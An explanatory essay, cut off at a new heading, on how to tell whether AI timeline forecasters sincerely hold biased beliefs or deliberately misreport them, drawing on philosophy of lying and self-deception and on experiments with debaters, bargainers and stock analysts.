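# Do AI forecasters believe what they say? Motivated belief and deliberate misreporting

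## What is the difference between misreporting a forecast and believing a biased one?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. People ask most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though forecasters define it differently and the date depends on the definition. Many of the best-known timelines come from people with something to gain from them. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. An early date can help such a company raise money and hire. People who campaign about the dangers of AI may also find early dates useful, while a professional sceptic's reputation depends on late ones.

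In a typical case, Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote on X on 31 August 2026 that AI would be able to do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compared this with Musk's April 2024 guess that AI smarter than any one human would probably arrive around the end of 2025. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, judges that the earlier guess failed. He says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars each time and got no reply.

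Musk may privately expect a later date and give 2027 for effect. He may sincerely expect 2027 because his judgement is biased towards what suits him. Or he may have weighed the evidence fairly and reached a convenient answer by coincidence. The wording of the post fits all three explanations equally well, and the missed date does little to distinguish them, since liars, wishful thinkers and unlucky forecasters who weighed the evidence fairly all miss.

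### Two gaps behind one date

A distortion can enter between the evidence and the belief, or between the belief and the words. The belief distortion, *b*, is the gap between what the evidence supports and what the forecaster believes. The reporting distortion, *s*, is the gap between what the forecaster believes and what the forecaster says. Adding them up gives the date the public hears:

report = evidence-based forecast + *b* + *s*

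Suppose the evidence supports 2040, the forecaster believes 2034, and the forecaster tells an interviewer 2030. Then *b* is 2034 − 2040, or −6 years, and *s* is 2030 − 2034, or −4 years. A minus sign means "earlier". But very different people could have given the interviewer the same answer:

| Forecaster | Evidence supports | Believes | Says | *b* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, and exaggerating on top | 2040 | 2034 | 2030 | −6 | −4 |
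| Biased but sincere | 2040 | 2030 | 2030 | −10 | 0 |
| Clear-sighted but lying | 2040 | 2040 | 2030 | 0 | −10 |
| Very biased, and toning it down | 2040 | 2027 | 2030 | −13 | +3 |
| Unbiased and sincere | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 | 0 | 0 |

A listener who knew that the evidence supports 2040 could work out that the two distortions total −10 years, but not how large each one is. A long track record would not separate them either. If someone's dates run ten years early on average, that average only estimates the sum of *b* and *s*. The two distortions can also pull in opposite directions, since a person who privately expects AGI very soon may well give a milder forecast to avoid sounding like a crank.

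In practice, nobody tells the listener the 2040 date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives about as careful an estimate as there is, from a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists and people with strong forecasting records. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that such a system exists, and gave a 25% chance of this by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These figures assume that it happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

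Other forecasters give dates for different events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the panel's answer with two other forecasts. The last prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company from its human staff. Depending on what Benaich means by AGI, someone could hold all three forecasts without contradiction.

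This uncertainty affects *b* but not *s*. If the evidence-based forecast is 2050 instead of 2040, the forecaster who believes 2034 has a *b* of −16 years. If it is 2027, *b* is +7, and the same person looks too cautious. In both cases *s* stays at −4, because it doesn't depend on the evidence-based forecast. In principle, then, someone could show that a forecaster misreported without having any view about when AGI will arrive, whereas showing bias always requires an estimate of the right answer. But *s* depends on a private belief, which is hard to observe for a different reason.

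Some apparent gaps between belief and report come from miscommunication. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their scenario explaining that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat longer. A long tail of late dates makes the median later than the mode. A reader who took 2027 for the median would compute a negative *s*, even though Kokotajlo and colleagues had not set out to mislead anyone.

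### Lying

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, in which a speaker makes a statement to another person that the speaker believes is false, intending that person to believe it is true. The other person can be the general public, as with a false report in a newspaper. A statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it or it happens to be true.

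This definition is a little awkward to apply to forecasts because they involve degrees of belief. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance but announces "we will have AGI by 2030" is asserting something they think is probably false, which is a lie if they mean to be believed. Someone who gives 2030 as their median when it is really 2034 is lying about their own estimate. But the person with the 30% estimate can sincerely say "we could have AGI by 2030", even if many listeners hear it as a promise.

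The traditional definition of lying also excludes a case that matters for company heads. The encyclopedia describes a crime boss who tells a suspected informant that there are no informants in the organisation. He doesn't expect the man to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss does. On the traditional definition, this is an attempt to deceive but not a lie. A founder might similarly give a date of 2030 without believing it, and not care whether a rival accepts it so long as the rival thinks the founder does. Deliberate misreporting is a broader term that includes this case, because it means stating a forecast that differs from what one believes in order to mislead.

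### Motivated reasoning and self-deception

A speaker with a sincere bias believes the date they give. The psychologist Kunda (1990) gives the standard account of how such a bias arises in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She distinguishes two kinds of goal. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and tends to use the methods that seem most appropriate. Someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer and tends to use the methods most likely to produce it.

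Motivated reasoning feels honest to the person doing it. People search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, then build a case that ought to convince a neutral observer. Kunda's example is a person who wants to succeed academically and so recalls past successes more readily than failures. Such people do not notice that they are using only part of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. But she also argues that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and that strong enough evidence forces them to accept unwelcome conclusions. That limit is probably loose for AI timelines, because there are respectable arguments for both 2030 and 2060, so a person leaning either way will find support.

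A biased belief need not be a motivated one, meaning a sincere belief shifted by what the believer gains from holding it. Kunda recounts an objection from the 1970s that nearly ended this line of research: people may reach self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions look more plausible given what they already thought. Something similar could be true of AI companies. If the people who found and join them are mostly those who already expected AGI soon, their forecasts as a group will skew early even if nobody's belief has shifted. From outside, this selection effect can look exactly like motivated belief.

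Self-deception is a stronger charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) minimally describes it as acquiring and keeping a false belief, because of some motive or emotion, despite evidence to the contrary. The person may behave as if partly aware of the truth. Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013) gives an example close to forecasting, in which a businesswoman sees signs that her firm will fail, maintains that things are picking up, and even takes out a loan. The loan suggests that she believes what she says, since a liar would want other people to carry that risk.

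Philosophers have long argued about whether she deceives herself on purpose. If self-deception resembles deceiving someone else, she must know that the firm is failing and set out to convince herself otherwise. But then she has to hold two contradictory beliefs and fall for a trick she knows is a trick. Donald Davidson tried to keep most of this account by dividing the mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he held that a person can believe something and also believe its negation, provided she keeps the two beliefs apart and never combines them into an open contradiction. In his view, the unwelcome belief prompts the effort to acquire the comfortable one.

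Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, thinks that ordinary self-deception requires neither a plan to deceive nor a hidden true belief. In his view it is enough, roughly, that a motive biases how a person handles the evidence, that this produces a false belief, and that the person's evidence favours the opposite conclusion. He later added that the person must be conscious of a significant chance of being wrong, and must mistake the biased reasoning for proper critical thought.

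Critics reply that Mele cannot explain why people come to believe only some of the things they want to be true, which an intention to deceive themselves would explain. Mele answers that people test a belief less strictly when being wrong about it would do them little harm. A founder who wrongly expects AGI soon may lose mostly other people's money, while one who wrongly expects it late may lose the company. That difference could bias the founder's forecast without any intention to bias it. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, takes a position between Mele's and his critics', that people deceive themselves through things they do intentionally, but without intending to deceive themselves.

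If Davidson is right about a particular forecaster, that person still believes in a date of 2040 at some level, and the belief might show in a private hedge or an oddly cautious contract. If Mele is right, there may be no such belief to find, and the forecaster will pass any test of sincerity because they are sincere. Mele's account looks like the better starting point for AI timelines, if only because it assumes less about minds that nobody can inspect. But he requires the belief to be false, which nobody can check for a forecast about 2030 until 2030. For forecasts, it makes more sense to define self-deception as forming or keeping a belief against the weight of one's evidence because one wants it to be true or useful, whether or not it turns out to be false.

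### Cases in between

Some speakers have no settled belief to misreport. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Frankfurt describes people who don't care whether what they say is true. A liar must think he knows the truth to steer others away from it, while a bullshitter picks whatever words suit his purpose without checking them against the facts. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who cares more about coming across as a patriot than about informing anyone about the Founding Fathers. The bullshitter hides that he isn't trying to get things right, though what he says may still be true.

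Frankfurt thinks this kind of talk is unavoidable wherever people have to speak about things they do not know. Heads of AI companies are in that position every time an interviewer asks them for a year. If a chief executive says "2028" because the interviewer wanted a date and that one sounded bold, *s* has no definite value, since there was no belief to subtract. A fair number of public timelines are probably produced partly in this way.

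A forecaster can also avoid unwelcome evidence. For example, a laboratory head might hear that a colleague has written a careful memo arguing for 2045 and never open it. Her forecast of 2034 may be fair given what she has read, but it is years too early given all the evidence available to her. So *b* depends on which evidence one counts. Mele's conditions do not cover avoidance because they refer to the data a person possesses. Lynch's middle position fits the laboratory head better, because she deliberately left the memo unread, even if she did not intend to mislead herself.

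Some forecasters report only the convenient part of what they believe. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance by 2029, puts the median at 2034, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it comes after 2055. This person tells investors only about the 20% chance by 2029 and tells a regulator considering urgent rules only about the 20% chance after 2055, and both statements are true. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, in a passage quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts as deception both true statements that mislead and deliberately withholding information when this leads someone to a false conclusion. Neither is a lie on the traditional definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a misleading true statement. A woman's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week, and she answers truthfully that her ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, without mentioning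 that she had a date with him the night before.

### Sincere, unbiased and correct

People arguing about AI forecasts often confuse three questions. A forecast is sincere if it matches what the forecaster believes, unbiased if that belief matches the evidence, and correct if it matches what happens, which the forecaster doesn't control.

A lie can turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, which the encyclopedia also discusses, a prisoner named Ibbieta tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks the man is somewhere else, but the comrade has moved to the cemetery, and the soldiers find him there. Similarly, if a chief executive believed AGI would arrive in 2040 but said 2030 to please investors, the forecast would be a lie even if AGI did arrive in 2030.

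Forecasters with a stake in the outcome have done fairly well recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and a listener who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done fairly well. Todd had argued in early 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result suits him, and he scored near-term progress rather than the arrival of AGI. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a convenient forecast must be a bad one. It also makes the expert panel's 2050 forecast a less reliable guide to what the evidence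 supports.

Honest people can be badly wrong. In December 2024 a survey asked more than a thousand published AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous ones. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, an error that did not help his own case. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was among the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", and there is no reason to doubt that he meant it.

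## How can incentives change what a person sincerely believes?

If an incentive changes what a person sincerely believes, it does so by affecting which evidence they look for, when they stop looking, how much weight they give each piece and what they later remember. A forecaster can't simply decide to believe in AGI by 2030 because an investor would like it.

The effect of incentives on sincere belief is hard to observe in ordinary life because people choose their jobs, so early forecasts from an AI company's staff may only reflect who joined. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning incentives at random and then asking everyone privately what they believe. In a large enough sample, a clear difference between groups with different incentives must come from the incentives.

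### From evidence to belief

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, gave 600 American online workers a general-knowledge test. Half of them then had to write an essay to persuade reviewers that they had done well, and only afterwards learned that they could also earn money by estimating their score accurately. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. Before the first task, some people in each half could choose ten of their own answers to check. Of the answers chosen by those about to write the essay, 80% were correct, compared with 67% for those about to estimate their score.

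The ten questions the essay writers checked were close to a fair sample of the whole test, so they had not gone looking for good news. The others had mostly checked harder questions, on which they did about 12 points worse than on the test overall. When Soldà and colleagues repeated this part with 100 students in a laboratory, the essay writers picked flattering questions, on which they scored 12 points above their true rate, while the others again leaned towards hard ones. So wanting to persuade can make people look for good news, or it can merely remove their interest in finding their own mistakes. A company head with an early timeline may not seek out flattering evidence, but may still never ask anyone for the best case against 2030.

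When a person stops searching also matters. The people who picked which answers to check all had to pick exactly ten, so the experiment offers no evidence on stopping, but a simple example shows how it could affect belief. Suppose a laboratory head reads memos one at a time, each equally likely to favour an early or a late date. She stops as soon as the early memos are ahead, and gives up after five. She will finish with the early memos ahead 11 times in 16, whereas a colleague who always reads all five will do so 8 times in 16. If she remembers only which side won, her stopping rule will mislead her. She could correct for this by keeping track of the margins, because her early wins are all by one memo, while in the remaining cases the late memos lead by 2.2 on average, which exactly offsets the greater number of early wins.

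People may also weigh good and bad news differently. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) gave people unreliable feedback on an intelligence test by showing them a coloured ball. People who had done well saw a black ball three times in four, and people who had done badly saw a red one three times in four. For example, someone who starts out 50% confident that they did well and sees one ball of each colour should stay at 50%, because the two cancel out. If they give the red ball only half its proper weight (measured in log-odds, the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up), they end at about 63%.

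It is unclear whether people give too much weight to good news about themselves. Soldà and colleagues cite two studies in which people did, but note that some later studies failed to replicate the result or found the opposite. Motivated belief doesn't require this bias, though. Someone who collects one-sided evidence will usually end up with a one-sided view even if they weigh each piece correctly, unless they also allow for how they collected it.

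Incentives can also change beliefs through memory. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, mention a study by Huffman and colleagues of managers who misremembered past feedback on their performance in ways that kept them overconfident. An AI forecaster could similarly remember a benchmark that AI systems beat two years earlier than expected and forget a product that never shipped.

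### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others, an idea he later developed with the psychologist William von Hippel. A liar has to keep two versions of events in mind, and the effort may show in slow answers or nervous behaviour. Someone who believes the false version has nothing to hide and no reason to feel guilty. If Trivers and von Hippel are right, people who expect to have to persuade someone should become more confident, and more confident people should be more persuasive.

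Schwardmann and van der Weele tested both predictions on 288 people in Munich, who took the intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The researchers told half the participants that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face interviews, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before any interviews, everyone privately stated their chance of being in the top two, with a €3 prize that rewarded accuracy. Accurate estimates would average 50%. The people who expected no interview averaged 58%, and those who expected one averaged 62%.

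That difference is small, and it loses statistical significance if one excludes a single person in the comparison group who gave a 5% chance. But a follow-up with 400 more people found a larger gap, 61% against 54%. The effect was also stronger among people who thought confidence helps in such interviews, as Trivers would expect. Schwardmann and van der Weele found no sign that people were trying to feel less guilty about lying or to look consistent to the experimenter.

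The experiment used the coloured balls to test whether confidence persuades. Some people saw the wrong colour by chance, which made them more or less confident for reasons unrelated to their ability. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the employers' estimate by about a third of a point, partly through what people said about themselves and partly through how they came across. However, the effect did not appear among employers who had first taken a short lesson in spotting lies. This result fits poorly with the hypothesis, because sincere confidence should help most against an audience that is good at catching liars.

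Other evidence on persuasiveness is also mixed. In the published version of their study, Soldà and colleagues describe their evidence that confidence persuades as only "suggestive". Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, who studied competitive debaters, found that judges gave higher scores to those whose beliefs happened to fit the side they had to argue. The evidence that people convince themselves before trying to persuade others is stronger than the evidence that doing so makes them more persuasive. Even solid evidence for both would not show that self-deception evolved to help people persuade others.

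### Belief as a trade-off

Economists have a more general account, in which a convenient belief has benefits and drawbacks and people tend towards the belief with the best balance of the two. They differ over what the benefits are. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker (2005) emphasise that optimists enjoy looking forward to success, though their optimism later leads to worse decisions. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2002) argue that confidence helps people stick at long projects they would otherwise put off or abandon, and in later work they add that it can impress other people. A founder who expects AGI in 2030 might gain in all these ways.

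A simplified version of this idea, which is not either pair's own model, shows how it works. Let *d* be the number of years by which a forecaster's belief moves earlier than the evidence supports. Each year of shift brings a benefit *a*, in money raised, staff hired or excitement. The cost of being wrong is (*c*/2)*d*², so it grows faster as the belief moves further from the evidence. The forecaster's net gain is

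*a*·*d* − (*c*/2)*d*²

One more year of shift always adds *a*, but it costs about *c*·*d*, which grows with the shift. The net gain is largest where these are equal, so

*d* = *a*/*c*

If *a* is 6 and *c* is 1, the belief moves six years. If the penalty for being wrong triples, so that *c* is 3, the belief moves only two years. The belief still shifts as long as there is any benefit, because a small departure from the evidence carries almost no penalty. A forecaster with a modest incentive should therefore show a modest bias, even if the penalty for errors is large.

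Only harm to the forecaster from being wrong counts towards *c*, and it counts for less if it is far away. Nobody can prove in 2026 that a forecast of AGI by 2036 is wrong, but the benefits of an early date arrive immediately. If the forecaster discounts the future by 10% a year and the harm comes in ten years' time, it has only about 39% of its full weight. With *a* at 6 and *c* at 3, the shift then grows from two years to just over five. If there is also only an even chance that anyone will remember the forecast, it grows to more than ten.

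This suggests that distant forecasts should be more biased than near ones, but the benefit may shrink with distance too, since few investors will care whether AGI comes in 2060 or 2065. Some distant forecasts also carry immediate risks. A company head who buys computing equipment on the assumption that AGI will arrive by 2030 risks the company, and may well think harder about the date than a commentator who risks nothing. The formula also leaves out Kunda's point that people can believe only what they can find reasons for, though it is easy to find reasons for a wide range of beliefs about AGI.

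A deeper problem is that the formula seems to require someone who knows the right date and then chooses how far to move away from it, which is the old puzzle about self-deception. Economists usually reply that the balancing may be unconscious. If so, the formula describes where beliefs tend to end up, and the biased searching and remembering described earlier would be how they get there.

### People with a side to argue

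The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), which paired 94 public policy and law students as plaintiff and defendant. Lecture notes by the economist Autor, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the procedure. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a traffic accident. Each privately guessed how much a judge who read the same material had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, losing money for every five minutes without one. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

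Some students learned their role before reading the case, and the others learned it only after reading the case and guessing what the judge had done. Pairs who knew their roles from the start disagreed more in their guesses and reached fewer settlements. Both groups had the same financial interest in winning by the time they negotiated, but only one had read the evidence with a side to defend. Autor's hypothesis is that reading evidence in a biased way is easier than changing an unbiased estimate after making it. If so, a timeline that someone worked out before having a stake in it deserves more trust than one worked out afterwards.

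More evidence does not necessarily reduce self-serving bias. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that extra background information made wage negotiators' judgements of fairness more self-serving. A likely reason is that more information gives each side more to choose from. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. The literature on AI timelines is very large, so forecasters also have a lot to choose from.

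Warning people about the bias doesn't help either. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report that students who knew about the bias expected it in their opponents but thought themselves immune. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. In 49 pairs of business students, the average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guesses was about $21,800 without this exercise and $4,700 with it. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

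Gneezy and colleagues also varied timing in *Bribing the Self* (2020), a study of 900 online workers who gave financial advice. All of them stood to earn a commission on one product, but some learned this before examining the products and others afterwards. According to Schwardmann and colleagues' tabulation of such experiments, the timing changed the share of advisers who believed their client would prefer the product with the commission by 34 percentage points. In a similar experiment by Chen and Gesche with 99 people, advisers with a commission were 17 percentage points more likely to buy the product for themselves, which is hard to explain as sales talk.

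Unlike most of these people, the debaters whom Schwardmann and colleagues studied had experience with their task. The researchers surveyed 473 people from 58 countries at four international competitions, where the rules assign each team a side at random. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without research. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side if it were. In a debate on free movement in the EU, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. Debaters also estimated the chance that the proposition side would win most of the parallel debates on the same motion.

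After those 15 minutes, the two sides differed by 7 percentage points on the facts and by 6 on who would win elsewhere. These gaps changed little after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, to about 5 and 8 points. More experienced and successful debaters showed less bias on the facts but no less on who would win. The debaters also divided some money between charities, and their assigned side had no reliable effect on this before the debate. On two of the three measures, debaters were divided more by their randomly assigned side than by their own politics.

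### Separating belief from talk

People with something to sell often exaggerate, so a confident answer may not be a sincere one. Most of these experiments therefore pay people for accurate answers given in private. The debaters, for example, gave a probability, and the closer it was to the truth, the better their chance of a cash prize. Under the scoring rule, a debater who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true does best by answering 60%. Neither the judges nor the other team saw the answers, so exaggerating gained a debater nothing and could lose them the prize. The reporting distortion should therefore fall to about zero, and any remaining difference between the two sides is in what they believe.

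It also matters whether people report their beliefs before or after trying to persuade someone. Soldà and colleagues waited until their essay writers had finished the essay before asking them to estimate their scores. The writers overestimated by about 0.8 of a question more than the other group did, but they may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just boasted to a reviewer. Schwardmann and van der Weele avoided this problem by asking people before they had tried to persuade anyone. In the debating study, people never answered the same factual question twice.

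To compare the experiments, Schwardmann and colleagues expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary.

| Experiment | Participants | Private judgement | Paid for accuracy? | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues (1995) | 94 students | The judge's award | Yes | 0.93 |
| Gneezy and colleagues | 900 online workers | Which product a client would prefer | No | 1.52 |
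| Schwardmann and van der Weele | 688 people, both experiments | Chance of being in the top two | Yes | 0.31 |
| Soldà and colleagues | 600 online workers | Own test score | Yes | 0.11 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | 473 debaters | Facts about the topic | Yes | 0.26 |

The largest effect comes from the experiment that did not pay for accurate beliefs, so some of it may reflect people reporting beliefs they didn't hold. The bargaining result is probably too high as well, since a 2019 replication found effects about half as large. The debaters' effects averaged about a fifth of those in laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may prefer striking results, and that laboratory researchers may pick material that leaves plenty of room for bias. The debaters, whose bias was real but moderate, are probably the better guide to a forecaster with a stake, because they were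 skilled, motivated and arguing about real issues.

### Objections

The sums in these experiments were tiny, so Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 at two online tournaments. The bias on factual questions did not detectably shrink. If losing the prize had been the main cost of error, the bias would have fallen by nine-tenths under the formula *d* = *a*/*c*.

However, this test was weaker than it sounds. A debater whose belief moves 3.5 points, half of the 7-point gap between the sides, lowers their chance of winning the prize by only about 0.12 percentage points. Even if the experimenters picked that answer for payment, the expected loss was about half a cent with the small prize and six cents with the large one. Debaters may not have noticed either amount. So the result doesn't show what would happen if a biased forecast could cost its author a lot of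 money. Large stakes might make people more careful, but the founder of an AI company usually also has large sums that depend on persuading people.

The experiments also cover only short periods. The debaters' beliefs moved within 15 minutes, and nobody checked whether the change lasted until the following week. A founder who makes the same pitch hundreds of times over several years could become more convinced of it, or could learn from failed predictions. Babcock and colleagues doubt that people learn much from such failures, since a litigant who loses can blame the judge. They also cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers and school contract negotiators may show the bias. But these professionals chose their side, or at least their career, so it is harder to tell whether the role caused the bias.

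Most people rate themselves above average on many skills, and this may not be wishful thinking. Suppose that half of a group of 100 founders are good at forecasting and half are bad. They all take an easy test, which every good forecaster and half of the bad ones pass. Then 75 people pass, and 50 of them are good. Each of the 75 can reasonably conclude that they have a two-thirds chance of being a good forecaster, so three-quarters of the group can think that they are probably in the better half without making a mistake. Schwardmann and van der Weele discuss a more general version of this argument by the economists Benoît and Dubra.

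The argument does not explain the difference between two randomly formed groups who take the same test. The result for debaters is slightly harder to defend against a similar objection, because each side spent 15 minutes thinking of arguments for its own case, and good arguments ought to change people's minds. But the debaters knew they had looked mainly for arguments on one side, and they apparently did not allow for that enough. Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns opinions or careers at random, so it is much harder to rule out that people have good reasons for their confidence. For example, an AI researcher whose early predictions happened to come true has a good reason to be confident about the next one.

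### Bias without anyone changing their mind

An organisation can also lean towards early dates because of who works there. Imagine 300 AI researchers, of whom 100 expect AGI in 2030, 100 in 2040 and 100 in 2050, for an average of 2040. A company that says it is about to build AGI will appeal most to people who think this is possible, so suppose it recruits 30 from the first group, 10 from the second and 5 from the third. The average among its 45 staff is then about 2034. No one has lied or changed their mind, and the company may have chosen the best applicant for every post.

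Promotion can push the average further. Schwardmann and van der Weele cite research finding that business students who described themselves as optimists found jobs more easily and rose faster, and other work suggesting that confidence helps people become leaders. If the company picks its leaders mainly from the 30 people who expect AGI in 2030, the public will hear a date earlier than the staff average. People who lose faith in early dates may also leave, and their replacements will have read the same recruitment page. At an organisation that attracts sceptics, selection can favour later dates instead.

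The remedies for motivated belief would do little about this selection effect. Paying the 45 staff for accuracy would produce the same answers, because they already say what they think. Averaging their forecasts would not remove the error either, because most of them err in the same direction. It would be more useful to know what they expected before they applied, and what the people who turned the company down expected.

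Selection can also contribute to motivated belief. A researcher who expected AGI in 2040 when she joined will work mostly with people who expect it in 2030, and they will write most of the memos she reads.

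## Do financial analysts believe their own biased forecasts, and how can anyone tell?

Some analysts don't believe their own forecasts. In 2000 and 2001, analysts at the investment bank Merrill Lynch ridiculed internet companies in internal e-mails while recommending their shares to the public. But many people in finance have put their own savings into the poor investments they recommended, which suggests that they believed the advice. Finance is a good place to study the difference between sincere bias and deliberate misreporting because its professionals leave many dated records, including ratings, numerical forecasts, house purchases and personal portfolios.

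Researchers who work from these records can't pay people for honest private answers the way experimenters can, so they have to find another sign of what a person believed and compare it with what that person told the public.

### Different advice for different audiences

A bank's stock analyst usually publishes both a recommendation on a company's shares, from "strong buy" down to "strong sell", and an earnings forecast, which estimates the company's profit per share. Recommendations tend to be too favourable, especially when the analyst is "affiliated", meaning that the analyst's bank has recently helped the company to issue shares. An affiliated analyst may be flattering a client, but may also be sincerely optimistic if the bank took on the company because its analyst already liked it.

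Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, tried to tell sincere bias from deliberate misreporting by using the fact that analysts' recommendations and earnings forecasts influence different investors. Trading records show that small investors follow recommendations without allowing for the bias. They also tend to buy after any new earnings forecast, whether it has gone up or down. Large investors discount recommendations, particularly those of affiliated analysts, but respond to whether a forecast has risen or fallen.

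An analyst who inflates a recommendation therefore attracts small investors and does little harm to her standing with large ones. Inflating an earnings forecast gains her less and risks her reputation with the investors who check it. Company managers strengthen these incentives, since they like a "buy" rating but prefer a low earnings forecast that the company can beat.

A sincere analyst who expects higher profits than other analysts do will usually also think the shares are worth buying. Among sincere analysts, better recommendations should therefore correlate positively with higher profit forecasts. Strategic analysts will pair glowing recommendations with ordinary or low forecasts, so among them the correlation should be weaker or negative.

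This two-audience test works because the belief distortion cancels out. Suppose a single scale of optimism covers both judgements, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the reporting distortions in the recommendation and the forecast:

recommendation = evidence + *b* + *s*₁

earnings forecast = evidence + *b* + *s*₂

recommendation − earnings forecast = *s*₁ − *s*₂

If the evidence supports a score of 0 and a sincere optimist believes +2, she reports +2 in both her share recommendation and her earnings forecast, so the difference is zero. A strategic analyst with the same belief might recommend the shares at +5 and forecast earnings at +1, a difference of 4. This can be calculated without knowing what the shares are really worth. But an analyst who exaggerates equally to both audiences also gets a difference of zero, so she would pass as sincere.

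Malmendier and Shanthikumar applied the test to American companies between 1994 and 2008. They limited the main comparison to recommendations and forecasts that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day. They also kept only analysts who were affiliated with some companies and unaffiliated with others, so that the two groups would not contain different kinds of people.

Better recommendations went with lower earnings forecasts among affiliated analysts, but with slightly higher ones among unaffiliated analysts, though the latter link was too weak to distinguish from chance. When an affiliated analyst's recommendation was one standard deviation more optimistic, the forecast was 59% more pessimistic than the affiliated average. A sincere optimist should be slow to give up both optimistic recommendations and optimistic forecasts, but affiliated analysts left "strong buy" recommendations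 in place 40 days longer than unaffiliated analysts did while updating their earnings forecasts at the same speed.

The statistical evidence is moderate. In the basic analysis, the difference between the two groups has a p-value of about 0.04 on a one-tailed test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would double that to about 0.08, although some other versions of the analysis give stronger results.

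Optimism about the distant future does not explain affiliated analysts' recommendations. It could have, because a recommendation is about the share price and an earnings forecast is about this year's profit, so an analyst could honestly expect a bad year followed by a good decade. But when Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked at forecasts of long-term growth, affiliated analysts were less optimistic than unaffiliated ones there too.

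It is harder to rule out that the recommendation was sincere and the forecast was false. An analyst who thinks highly of a company might understate its coming profits to help its managers beat the forecast. Malmendier and Shanthikumar think that affiliated analysts shade their last forecast before an announcement downwards. The difference *s*₁ − *s*₂ shows that at least one of the two judgements departs from the analyst's belief, but not which one.

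The test is much weaker evidence about any one analyst. Malmendier and Shanthikumar scored each pair of judgements, with a positive score meaning the recommendation was more optimistic than the forecast. They found positive scores in 56% of pairs and concluded that strategic distortion is widespread. But random noise alone would make about half the scores positive, and the typical gap was tiny, with a median of 0.02 when most scores ran from −2 to +2.

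The evidence that the behaviour persists is more convincing. Analysts with a positive score for a company had another positive score for the same company 62% of the time, compared with 49% for analysts without one. For a different company, the figures were 55% and 51%. But about two-thirds of the analysts in the main comparison supplied only one or two pairs, far too few to conclude that any particular analyst was lying.

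### Buying what they recommend

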